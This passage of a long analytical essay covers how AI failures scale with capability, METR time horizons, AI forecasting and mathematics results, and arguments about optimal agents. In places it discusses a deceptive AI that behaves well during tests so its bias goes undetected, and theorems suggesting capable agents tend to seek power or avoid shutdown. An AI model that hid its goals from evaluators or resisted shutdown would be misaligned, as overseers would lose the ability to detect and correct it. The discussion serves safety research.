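Across all these tasks, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more scattered.

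Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make answers more scattered. A model may keep reasoning because it is stuck, and then give whichever answer it reached last. When the researchers allowed more reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This fits Ajayi's finding that turning reasoning on usually makes preferences more consistent.

On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions their bias fell faster than their variance.

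To study this in a simpler setting, Hägele and colleagues trained small language models to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer's task was to reach the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

*f*(*x*) = ½ (*x* − *b*)ᵀ *A* (*x* − *b*)

where *b* is the lowest point and *A* sets the shape of the bowl, which was much steeper in some directions than in others. At each step, the model read its current position as a string of digits and wrote the next move. The researchers then let it run on its own moves from different starting points and measured how far it ended up from *b*.

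Error-incoherence rose as the models took more steps. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably through a long sequence of steps. If this holds for much larger systems, their remaining failures will be mostly erratic. But the experiment used a single, perfectly specified goal, so it couldn't test what happens when training rewards the wrong thing.

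### The dispute over error-incoherence

The original paper called this measure simply "incoherence", and *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that readers would take the word in its ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost totally incoherent even though it is rarely wrong, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. Neither score indicates how well a system could pursue a harmful goal.

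According to the critique, the paper also emphasized its results selectively. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with model size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. Another objection was that the imitation optimizer provided no evidence about wrong goals either, because the smaller models had the right objective but lacked the skill to reach it.

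Another reader thought the main finding was trivial, since everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks. The comparison of longer and shorter attempts at the same question largely answers this objection. Someone else pointed out that the best strategy is often random, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a measure that treats variation as a fault would count a perfect player as incoherent. This doesn't affect Hägele's own tasks, most of which have one correct result, but it is a good reason not to apply the measure to games, negotiation or creative work.

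One commenter defended the paper's approach, arguing that a capable system with a wrong goal should know how to achieve that goal, so it should fail in the same way each time. Scattered failures would therefore be some evidence that a model has no such goal. The critique's author replied that a deceptive system would look friendly while people were measuring it, so its only visible errors might be random.

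Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended, and that the formula would count this as bias. But the formula can't detect that bias if the system behaves well during every test.

Sohl-Dickstein also defended the paper's reading of the evidence. He considers the link between longer tasks and scattered errors extremely robust, and the effect of model size complex. He still expects the failures of more capable models to be more scattered overall, because people will give those models longer tasks. He also thinks a model's few errors would be much better scattered, because any unintended goal would then not persist from one attempt to the next.

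One of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The current paper uses "error-incoherence", and its abstract now concludes that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate "error-incoherence" rather than "incoherence". Hägele and colleagues made similar changes to their blog post. They revised a heading from the claim that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" to the claim that it doesn't imply more coherent errors, and they describe their results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures.

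The paper itself gives a reason why its pattern might reverse in very capable systems. It divides bias into two parts:

bias = deviation from the training objective + deviation of that objective from what people intended

As a model improves, its variance and its deviation from the training objective both shrink, but a mistake in the objective remains. If the developers in the plank example trained their model with a tape measure that reads 1 cm too high, a perfect learner would answer 101 cm every time, and its error-incoherence would be zero. The forecast of scattered failures therefore depends on developers choosing the right objectives. Hägele and colleagues say that mistakes in the objectives would come to account for most of the error.

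### How long agents can work reliably

Several critics thought an agent's ability to stay on course through a long task matters more than whether it repeats the same errors. One doubted that agents were becoming less coherent, since AI companies are competing to make them work on longer tasks. Another argued that to solve a new problem, an agent must break it into familiar parts and keep track of the plan while working through them. Without this ability, the critic said, a society of AI researchers would achieve little, whatever kind of model it ran on.

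The nonprofit METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a human expert would take. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

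| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 55 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The GPT-4 figure comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and the GPT-5 figure from METR's page. The two Claude Opus figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR has changed its set of tasks over time, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, and about four months since 2023 on METR's revised tasks.

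The horizons of the best models are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) also estimated that correcting for errors in the human completion times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

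The upward trend in time horizons is much more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR published new results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker where success depends on judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations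 useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Success half the time is also a low standard for reliable work. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates that leading models had an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes when their 50% horizon was about two hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 20 minutes. In both cases, the 80% horizon was roughly a third of the 50% one, which is what a constant risk of an unrecoverable mistake would produce:

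success rate on a task of length *t* = 0.5^(*t* / *h*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.9 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks.

The risk of failure differs between tasks of the same length, though. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, variance would account for only a sixth of its pass-or-fail error.

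Most of GPT-5's failures at this length were therefore repeatable in the sense that another attempt would have failed too. But an agent that always fails a task may go wrong in a different way each time, so its errors can count as consistent if researchers record only the failure and inconsistent if they also record what the agent did.

Mistakes can also accumulate within a single attempt. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which models that didn't reason before each step made more errors after they had already made some. With reasoning on, a Qwen3 model was still about as accurate at the hundredth turn as at the start. Models that try to correct themselves sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

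Time horizons reflect skill as well as consistency. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer steps and can often write a program in one go. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent can keep working toward a goal for 12 hours.

Growing horizons are also compatible with Hägele's results. If an agent's failure rate fell from 50% to 5% and the remaining failures were all erratic, its horizon would lengthen while its errors became more incoherent. The critics are right that the lower failure rate matters more for what the agent can achieve, but error-incoherence is still relevant to guessing what will happen when it fails.

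Of the three properties, steady work on long tasks has risen most clearly with capability, and the trend will probably continue in larger systems because developers train directly for steady work. But other people set the goals in these tests, and an agent can work steadily on whatever task it receives without necessarily having a lasting goal of its own. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, cite several studies in which a model's persona, the character it presents to users, drifted during long conversations or work sessions.

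### Training models to be consistent

Developers can train models for consistency directly instead of waiting for it to emerge with size. Jhaveri and colleagues describe two kinds of such training. One teaches a model to estimate how reliable its own answers are, for example by rewarding it for expressing uncertainty instead of guessing. The other teaches it to behave the same way when only an irrelevant detail of the request changes.

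In the second method, a developer might ask a model a factual question twice, once plainly and once with a remark that the user believes a wrong answer. Training then pushes the second response toward the first. Some researchers apply this to the model's words and others to its internal activity. Ajayi and colleagues note that this training can reduce flattery and make models harder to trick into breaking their rules.

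Consistency training can make a model's answers agree without making them correct. In the plank example, it might turn the small model's answers of 106 cm and 112 cm into 109 cm every time. That would eliminate the variance but reduce the mean squared error only from 90 to 81. The same change would eliminate the large model's error. Such training therefore helps most when a model's average answer is already right. Jhaveri and colleagues mention evidence that consistency training can reinforce harmful traits as well as good ones.

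Developers can also train a model's preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of US citizens, using census data and a language model, and recorded what share *p* of them chose option A over option B. They then adjusted another model to minimize

loss = −*p* log P(A) − (1 − *p*) log P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities of giving each answer. The loss is lowest when P(A) equals *p*. This training reduced the model's political bias and carried over to new questions.

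It might not make preferences more consistent, though. An assembly's majority votes can form a cycle, as those of Bales's company board do, and a model that copied those votes would have the same cyclic preferences.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their ladders as a training signal. The correct order of the steps is known in advance, so a computer could score a model's answers. But a model could get a perfect score by ignoring the ladder and always choosing the same side, so developers would also have to reward it for responding to improvements in the outcome, at least where the comparison is close.

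How well such training works will depend on how far it generalizes beyond the examples developers think of. KataGo's practice on some loops did not protect it from others. Similarly, a language model trained to ignore a user's mistaken opinion might still change its answer in response to some other irrelevant detail.

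## How far AI has passed human experts in forecasting, mathematics and research

For most real work, no solver can compute the best possible answers, so researchers compare an AI's answers with those of human experts. The experts were clearly far from optimal in fields where AI now does much better than they do. Where AI only matches them, they may have been close to optimal, or AI may not have surpassed them yet.

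### Forecasting scores

The usual measure of forecasting skill is the Brier score, the squared error from the earlier election example. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that a candidate will win scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the candidate wins and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the candidate loses.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, which turns a Brier score *B* into an index:

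index = 100 × (1 − √*B*)

A perfect forecaster would score 100 on the index. The human benchmark is the median forecast of "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The index scores below come from *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), and the last column shows them converted back to approximate Brier scores.

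| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary language models | over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Best specialized AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |

The best AI systems score within 0.001 of superforecasters at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the best model was still 0.020 behind in October 2025.

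The leading forecasting system in July 2026 came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that this system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

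The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, which weakens the comparison. The institute adjusts for difficulty but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in the past. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair.

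The forecasting website Metaculus gives both sides the same questions at the same time and hides the human forecasts from the bots. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals, or "Pros", into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(*p* of bots / *p* of Pros)

where each *p* is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A negative score means the Pros did better. The scores in the table come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column shows what a gap of that size would mean on a question where the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% chance.

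| Season | Bot team's average score | Pros' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 56.0% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 59.7% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 61.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 is far too small to distinguish from luck. For spring, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could really have been slightly better.

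Individual Pros have kept more of an advantage. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone, on 20 August 2026, and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, treats such results as closer to an exhibition match than a strict test.

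### Whether AI forecasters beat the market price

Half the questions in each ForecastBench round come from prediction platforms. Most of these platforms are markets where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Forecasters usually see the price from ten days before their answers are due, so they could submit that price as their forecast.

Most AI systems entered in ForecastBench would have scored better on market questions by copying the market price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries, nearly all of them AI systems, with the market and found that 442 scored significantly worse. None was demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the market index without seeing the price and 68.1 when they saw it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

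This mistake counts against efficiency because it was foreseeable. A person who knew nothing about the questions could have improved these models' forecasts by telling them to submit the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about leading models and found that superforecasters had added far more information.

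Cassi's system and the superforecasters did best against the market. Cassi's average Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better on their own set of questions. Dominus notes that chance would produce about two results this good among so many entries. But others had singled out these two beforehand, which makes luck less likely. If the superforecasters' lead is real, market prices are not the best possible forecasts.

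### Whether forecasting has a nearby ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at geopolitical forecasting. The prediction has held so far, since AI has caught up with the Metaculus Pros but has not surpassed them. The Pros are a suitable team for comparison, although Metaculus's questions also cover subjects such as business and science.

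That doesn't show that people are close to the limit, because AI reached their level only in 2026 and may still be improving. In July, Astral Codex Ten predicted a fairly clear answer within a year and a decisive one within two.

There is some evidence that neither side has reached the limit. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The teams must therefore have disagreed on many questions, and disagreement between equally good forecasters means that a better forecast exists. Let their probabilities be *a* and *b*, and let the result *r* be 1 or 0. Then

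[ (*a* − *r*)² + (*b* − *r*)² ] / 2 − [ (*a* + *b*)/2 − *r* ]² = (*a* − *b*)² / 4

The left side is the forecasters' average Brier score minus the Brier score of their averaged forecast. The right side is positive whenever the forecasters disagree, so averaging helps. If one says 60% and the other 80%, averaging improves on their average score by 0.2²/4 = 0.01, whatever the outcome. If they differ by 10 points, the gain is only 0.0025. This proves that there is some room for improvement, but doesn't show that there is much.

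AI forecasters also make errors that don't come from randomness in the world. De Neufville reports that they can't open some web pages that people can read, and sometimes misapply the rules of probability. They have been weaker on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a certain party won an election. Specialists Alexander consulted for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters at these questions.

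Forecasters have made a more striking error about AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A single surprise is weak evidence against a 5% forecast, but Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters had repeatedly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. People can correct an error that keeps going in the same direction, so this one is reducible.

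Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates that the best possible AI might give an average probability of 54% to 62% to events that happen but that a market of skilled forecasters had priced at 50%. For a well-calibrated forecaster, this would improve the expected Brier score on 50–50 questions from 0.25 to between 0.23 and 0.19. That is a gain of 0.02 to 0.06, compared with the 0.04 that separates superforecasters from ordinary people on ForecastBench.

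The estimates rest on loose analogies, one of which assumes that the best forecasters are as far from the best possible performance as chess grandmasters are. The essay describes some of its figures as napkin arithmetic, so the estimates show little more than that a moderate gain is plausible.

Headroom also depends on the subject. The essay puts prediction markets only 0.04 ahead of always answering 50% on sports results, while the Pros are 0.13 ahead on Metaculus's questions. Sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep their teams evenly matched, which leaves little for a forecaster to discover. The outcomes of half of ForecastBench's market questions are already nearly settled, with prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so even an optimal agent could improve the average score on them only slightly.

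### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without that information, it had no clear advantage.

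This shows that it is possible to be better than ordinary people at changing stated opinions. It doesn't test the prediction, because the participants had little to lose, as in earlier tests, and the human debaters weren't trained persuaders. Nobody has measured the best possible result, and some people may refuse to act against their interests whatever anyone says.

### Mathematics

AI has had much more room to surpass human experts in mathematics than in forecasting. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

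About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026). *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error.

Mathematicians had not found these results, so their performance was below what was possible. But it isn't clear how much of the gap was due to skill. A mathematician can study only a few hard problems closely in a year, while the model could try thousands, and some of the 372 problems may have stayed open because few people had worked on them. This still counts as room to improve on human performance, but it comes partly from speed and copying, which let machines do more without better judgement.

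The 9% figure also doesn't measure how far the model is from an optimal agent. Most prompts were single attempts, so the model might have solved more problems with more effort. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 3,600 or so problems have solutions that a mathematician or machine could find.

### An algorithm that reaches a known limit

The limit is known for one result from November 2026. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If a cable between towns A and B costs 3, one between B and C costs 4, and one between A and C costs 6, the cheapest network uses the first two and costs 7.

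Any method has to read the cost of every possible link, because one that it skipped might have been the cheapest. Its running time must therefore grow at least in proportion to *m*, the number of possible links. Khanna, Putterman and Song found a deterministic method (one that makes no random choices) whose running time grows no faster than that, so any further improvement in speed can only be by a constant factor.

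Aaronson (November 2026) describes the work in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra). Their role was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

The problem had been open for decades, but there was very little room for a faster method. In 2000, Bernard Chazelle published a deterministic method whose running time was proportional to *m* times a factor that grows extremely slowly and is at most about 4 for any network of practical size. The new method removes that factor, which is a major theoretical advance but may make no practical difference when planning real networks, such as cable routes.

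People may have reached the limit without knowing it. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method and proved that, up to a constant factor, it is as fast as any deterministic method that works by comparing costs. They couldn't say how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing costs, their method must always have run in linear time. Mathematicians lacked a proof of this, and AI supplied the ideas for one.

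### Records with no known limit

The search for unusual elliptic curves is at the other extreme. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and mathematicians look for solutions in which *x* and *y* are both fractions. A straight line through two such solutions usually meets the curve at a third, so a few starting solutions can generate infinitely many more. The curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all the solutions of this kind.

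Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches improved on people's results using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026).

Nobody knows whether ranks have a maximum, so the three-point improvement doesn't show how much room is left. The record of 32 may be the highest possible rank, or there may be infinitely many higher ranks to find.

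### Choosing experiments

Research also requires deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A person or a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, measured by how much computation the experiments used to reach a given result. If the best expert's experiments had needed 230 hours of computer time, for example, the model's would have needed 100.

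Models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a 2.3-fold lead takes about three and a half months to build, so models probably matched the experts' best attempts around the middle of 2026. Unlike in forecasting, they then moved clearly ahead within a few months.

The trend can't continue forever on the same tasks, because even a researcher who guessed the right answer immediately would usually need at least one experiment to confirm it. Nobody has worked out the least computation each task requires, so the model could be close to the minimum or still be using many times more than it needs.

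### Judging research proposals

Models have done much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested them on 92 pairs of proposals, asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

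With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% needn't mean that a model is worse than chance. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to attribute to luck.

TasteVal and TASTE also check answers differently. TasteVal measures results, such as whether an experiment wastes computation, while TASTE relies on experts' opinions because the value of a safety proposal may not become clear for years. Developers can train models much more easily against measured results than against opinions, which may explain part of the difference.

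Expert labels also limit how much superhuman skill a test like TASTE could detect. Suppose two equally good experts each pick the better proposal with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.77

This gives *q* ≈ 0.87. A perfect judge would agree with one expert's labels only 87% of the time, because the expert would be wrong about the rest. A model that scored 87% might be perfect, or it might have learned to copy the experts, including their mistakes. Current models score too far below 87% for expert error to explain their low scores, but it would complicate any later claim that they had passed the experts.

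### Why a lead over experts doesn't measure the remaining distance

AI results have shown a lot of room to improve on human experts in mathematics and in choosing experiments with measurable results, but little so far in ordinary short-term forecasting. AI hasn't matched experts at judging safety proposals, so its results there can't show how much better than experts it is possible to be.

A system's lead over experts is only a minimum for headroom (*o* − *h*), because the best possible result is at least as good as the system's. The lead puts no upper limit on how far the system is from the best possible result (*o* − *s*). GPT-6.2 Astra's spanning-tree method improved only slightly on the running times people had already guaranteed, yet it is within a constant factor of the best possible running time. Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient as the experts at choosing experiments, but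 its distance from the optimum is unknown.

An AI's lead also depends on which people take part. Better experts in TasteVal would have reduced Opus 5.5's lead. Top forecasters already use AI to find information, so their results may improve along with those of the AI systems they compete against. A forecasting contest could then stay close for years while both sides moved a long way toward the limit.

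To measure how far AI remains from optimal, researchers need to know the best possible result independently, for example from the proof that any spanning-tree method must read its whole input. In forecasting, *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which players build civilizations, could provide a partial substitute for such a proof. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using the game to study conditional and causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times. They could also use these replays to estimate how often each outcome follows from a given position. A forecaster who knew those frequencies would have the best possible expected score, so researchers could measure how far people and AI fall short of it, at least inside the game.

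## Which predictions about AI need near-optimal behaviour

For most real tasks, nobody knows how far AI is from the best possible result. But most predictions that people draw from the idea of an optimal agent also follow from weaker assumptions, so they don't depend on AI being near-optimal.

Suppose a system always chooses an action whose expected utility, by its own values, is within ε of the best available. It will then avoid any action *a* for which

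EU(best action) − EU(*a*) > ε

A prediction needs near-optimal behaviour mainly when the options are close in value. In the earlier umbrella example, bringing the umbrella was worth 7.4 and leaving it at home was worth 7.0. An agent that never falls more than 0.1 short of the best option will bring it, but one that can fall a full point short might do either. If rain is certain, the values become 6 and 0, and both agents will bring it.

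The shortfall has to be small in the particular situation, and a good average doesn't guarantee that, as KataGo's blunders with loops show.

### What each prediction requires

Arbital's scale of ability links several of its levels to predictions. The table adds predictions about power and exploitable weaknesses. "High-human" means matching exceptionally able people.

| Prediction | Weakest assumption that supports it |
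|---|---|
| The system may surprise people with a tactic | Some unusual skill, even if it is weaker than people overall |
| The system will probably see an opportunity that people see | High-human skill in that domain |
| The system won't choose plan X, because people can see that plan Y serves its goals better | Efficiency in that domain |
| The system may win from a much worse starting position | Strongly superhuman skill |
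| The system will tend to seek power or avoid shutdown | Goals that power would serve, and enough skill to pursue it |
| No opponent can exploit the system | Almost no exploitability, which in chess or Go means near-perfect play |
| No later system will do much better | Near-optimal performance |

If a skilled engineer can find an unsecured way into a computer network, an AI that hacks as well as the best people will probably find it too. The network's owners should prepare for that even if the AI is far from optimal.

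A common way to reject bad predictions about AI is to argue that an efficient system would not make a mistake people can foresee. In films, for example, a machine often loses because it can't understand why people sacrifice themselves for each other. The audience can predict this mistake, and a reader of Arbital's entry on efficiency noticed that an efficient system would already have overcome the problem.

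The same reasoning can fail when an agent isn't efficient. Someone might have wrongly predicted that KataGo would defend its loop, because defending wins the game and playing elsewhere loses it. High-human skill makes an obviously inferior plan unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

Being safe from every opponent requires much more than efficiency relative to people. KataGo was vulnerable to the loop attack before anyone knew of it. The poker program is close to safe from every opponent, but Go is too large a game for the same calculation.

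### Christiano's objection to efficiency

Paul Christiano's objection about corporations, under Arbital's efficiency entry, was part of a broader complaint. He had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depended on epistemic efficiency, which he took to mean roughly being smarter than people in every way. Most discussions concern systems that are smarter in some ways.

Christiano thought that neither the safety problem nor AI's economic value changes fundamentally when a system overtakes people at the last skill at which they were better. The only fundamental change at that point is in how hard it is for people to do anything useful. Many interesting conclusions therefore follow from efficiency, but almost none of them require it.

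He added that assuming a system is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. For example, such a system would not misread an instruction in a way that its users could have predicted. Christiano was willing to assume, at least as a first step, something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate, and he traced many of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to this.

Yudkowsky conceded that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption", meaning that it is stronger than the intended conclusion requires. He defended it because he thought enough cognitive power would very plausibly produce it, and because it offers a short reply to people who predict that a powerful AI will follow a plan they could improve on. It also distinguishes superintelligences from corporations, which he considers much weaker.

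Christiano seems right about when AI becomes dangerous or valuable, and Yudkowsky about which predictions of a very capable system's behaviour to reject. But Yudkowsky claimed that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain isn't relevant, since it couldn't even play superhuman chess. This contradicts Arbital's own scale, which dates superhuman chess to 2006 and efficient chess to around 2016. Similarly, a system could be dangerous at hacking even if experts could still improve some of its choices.

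### Whether to study optimal policies

A similar dispute arose over reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and an optimal policy has the highest possible expected reward. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain simplified environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep the agent alive and its options open. They conjectured that under such policies the agent would also tend to gather resources, leaving fewer for other agents.

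In a forum discussion of Turner's work, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He said an optimal human would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information, which does not help predict what real humans do.

Turner replied that developers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, and that researchers should understand optimal behaviour even if real agents never reach it. He also argued that anyone who thinks a design is unsafe at the optimum but safe in practice should have a strong explanation.

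Turner later wrote that Ngo was right, and that ignoring him was a serious error that made Turner's work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that a system represents internally and uses in planning, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

The convergence argument is weak for modern AI. The proofs cover methods that store a separate value for every situation, and Ngo answered that almost none of these proofs extend to the neural networks developers use for difficult tasks. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. If the reward depends on the screen after 1,000 steps, most reward functions make it optimal to leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it. But DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, explores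 too little to leave the room, even when the reward is for collecting items outside it.

Another algorithm, Go-Explore, searches much more widely, so the optimal policy is probably a better guide to its behaviour. Studying optimal policies can therefore indicate what an agent will do once it explores well enough, but not whether training will produce that level of exploration.

Turner's best argument in the discussion doesn't depend on optimality. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was confident that Kasparov would not let him force checkmate in two moves. That prediction requires only that Kasparov be good enough to avoid a mistake Turner can foresee. Similarly, if people can see that shutdown would defeat most goals, a capable agent with one of those goals can probably see it too.

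Ngo also objected that an agent's goals may differ from the reward that trained it. If neural networks learn rules of conduct easily but find long-range planning very hard, as they might, they could do well on almost any reward without trying to gain power. Turner and Tadepalli accept that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce a system that tries to maximize it.

### Seeking power without being optimal

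Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision-making process is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if, whenever its settings lead it to favour A, rearranging those settings makes it favour B.

Their example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three final outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Suppose the agent values these at 10, 5 and 0, so it chooses death. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes it survive. Every set of values that favours death therefore has two rearrangements that favour survival. In general, if there are *n* distinct ways to retarget each such setting, then

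settings that favour B ≥ *n* × settings that favour A

where the count covers all the rearrangements of any one setting. The agent doesn't have to maximize anything. One that picks among the three outcomes at random survives two thirds of the time. An agent built to choose death whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

Skill still matters, because an agent can't be retargeted toward something it can't reach. For example, changing the value of the items can't make DQN leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, since developers want methods that can teach many different tasks.

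This removes the need for optimality but doesn't show that AI will try to take power from humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that power would help with most goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

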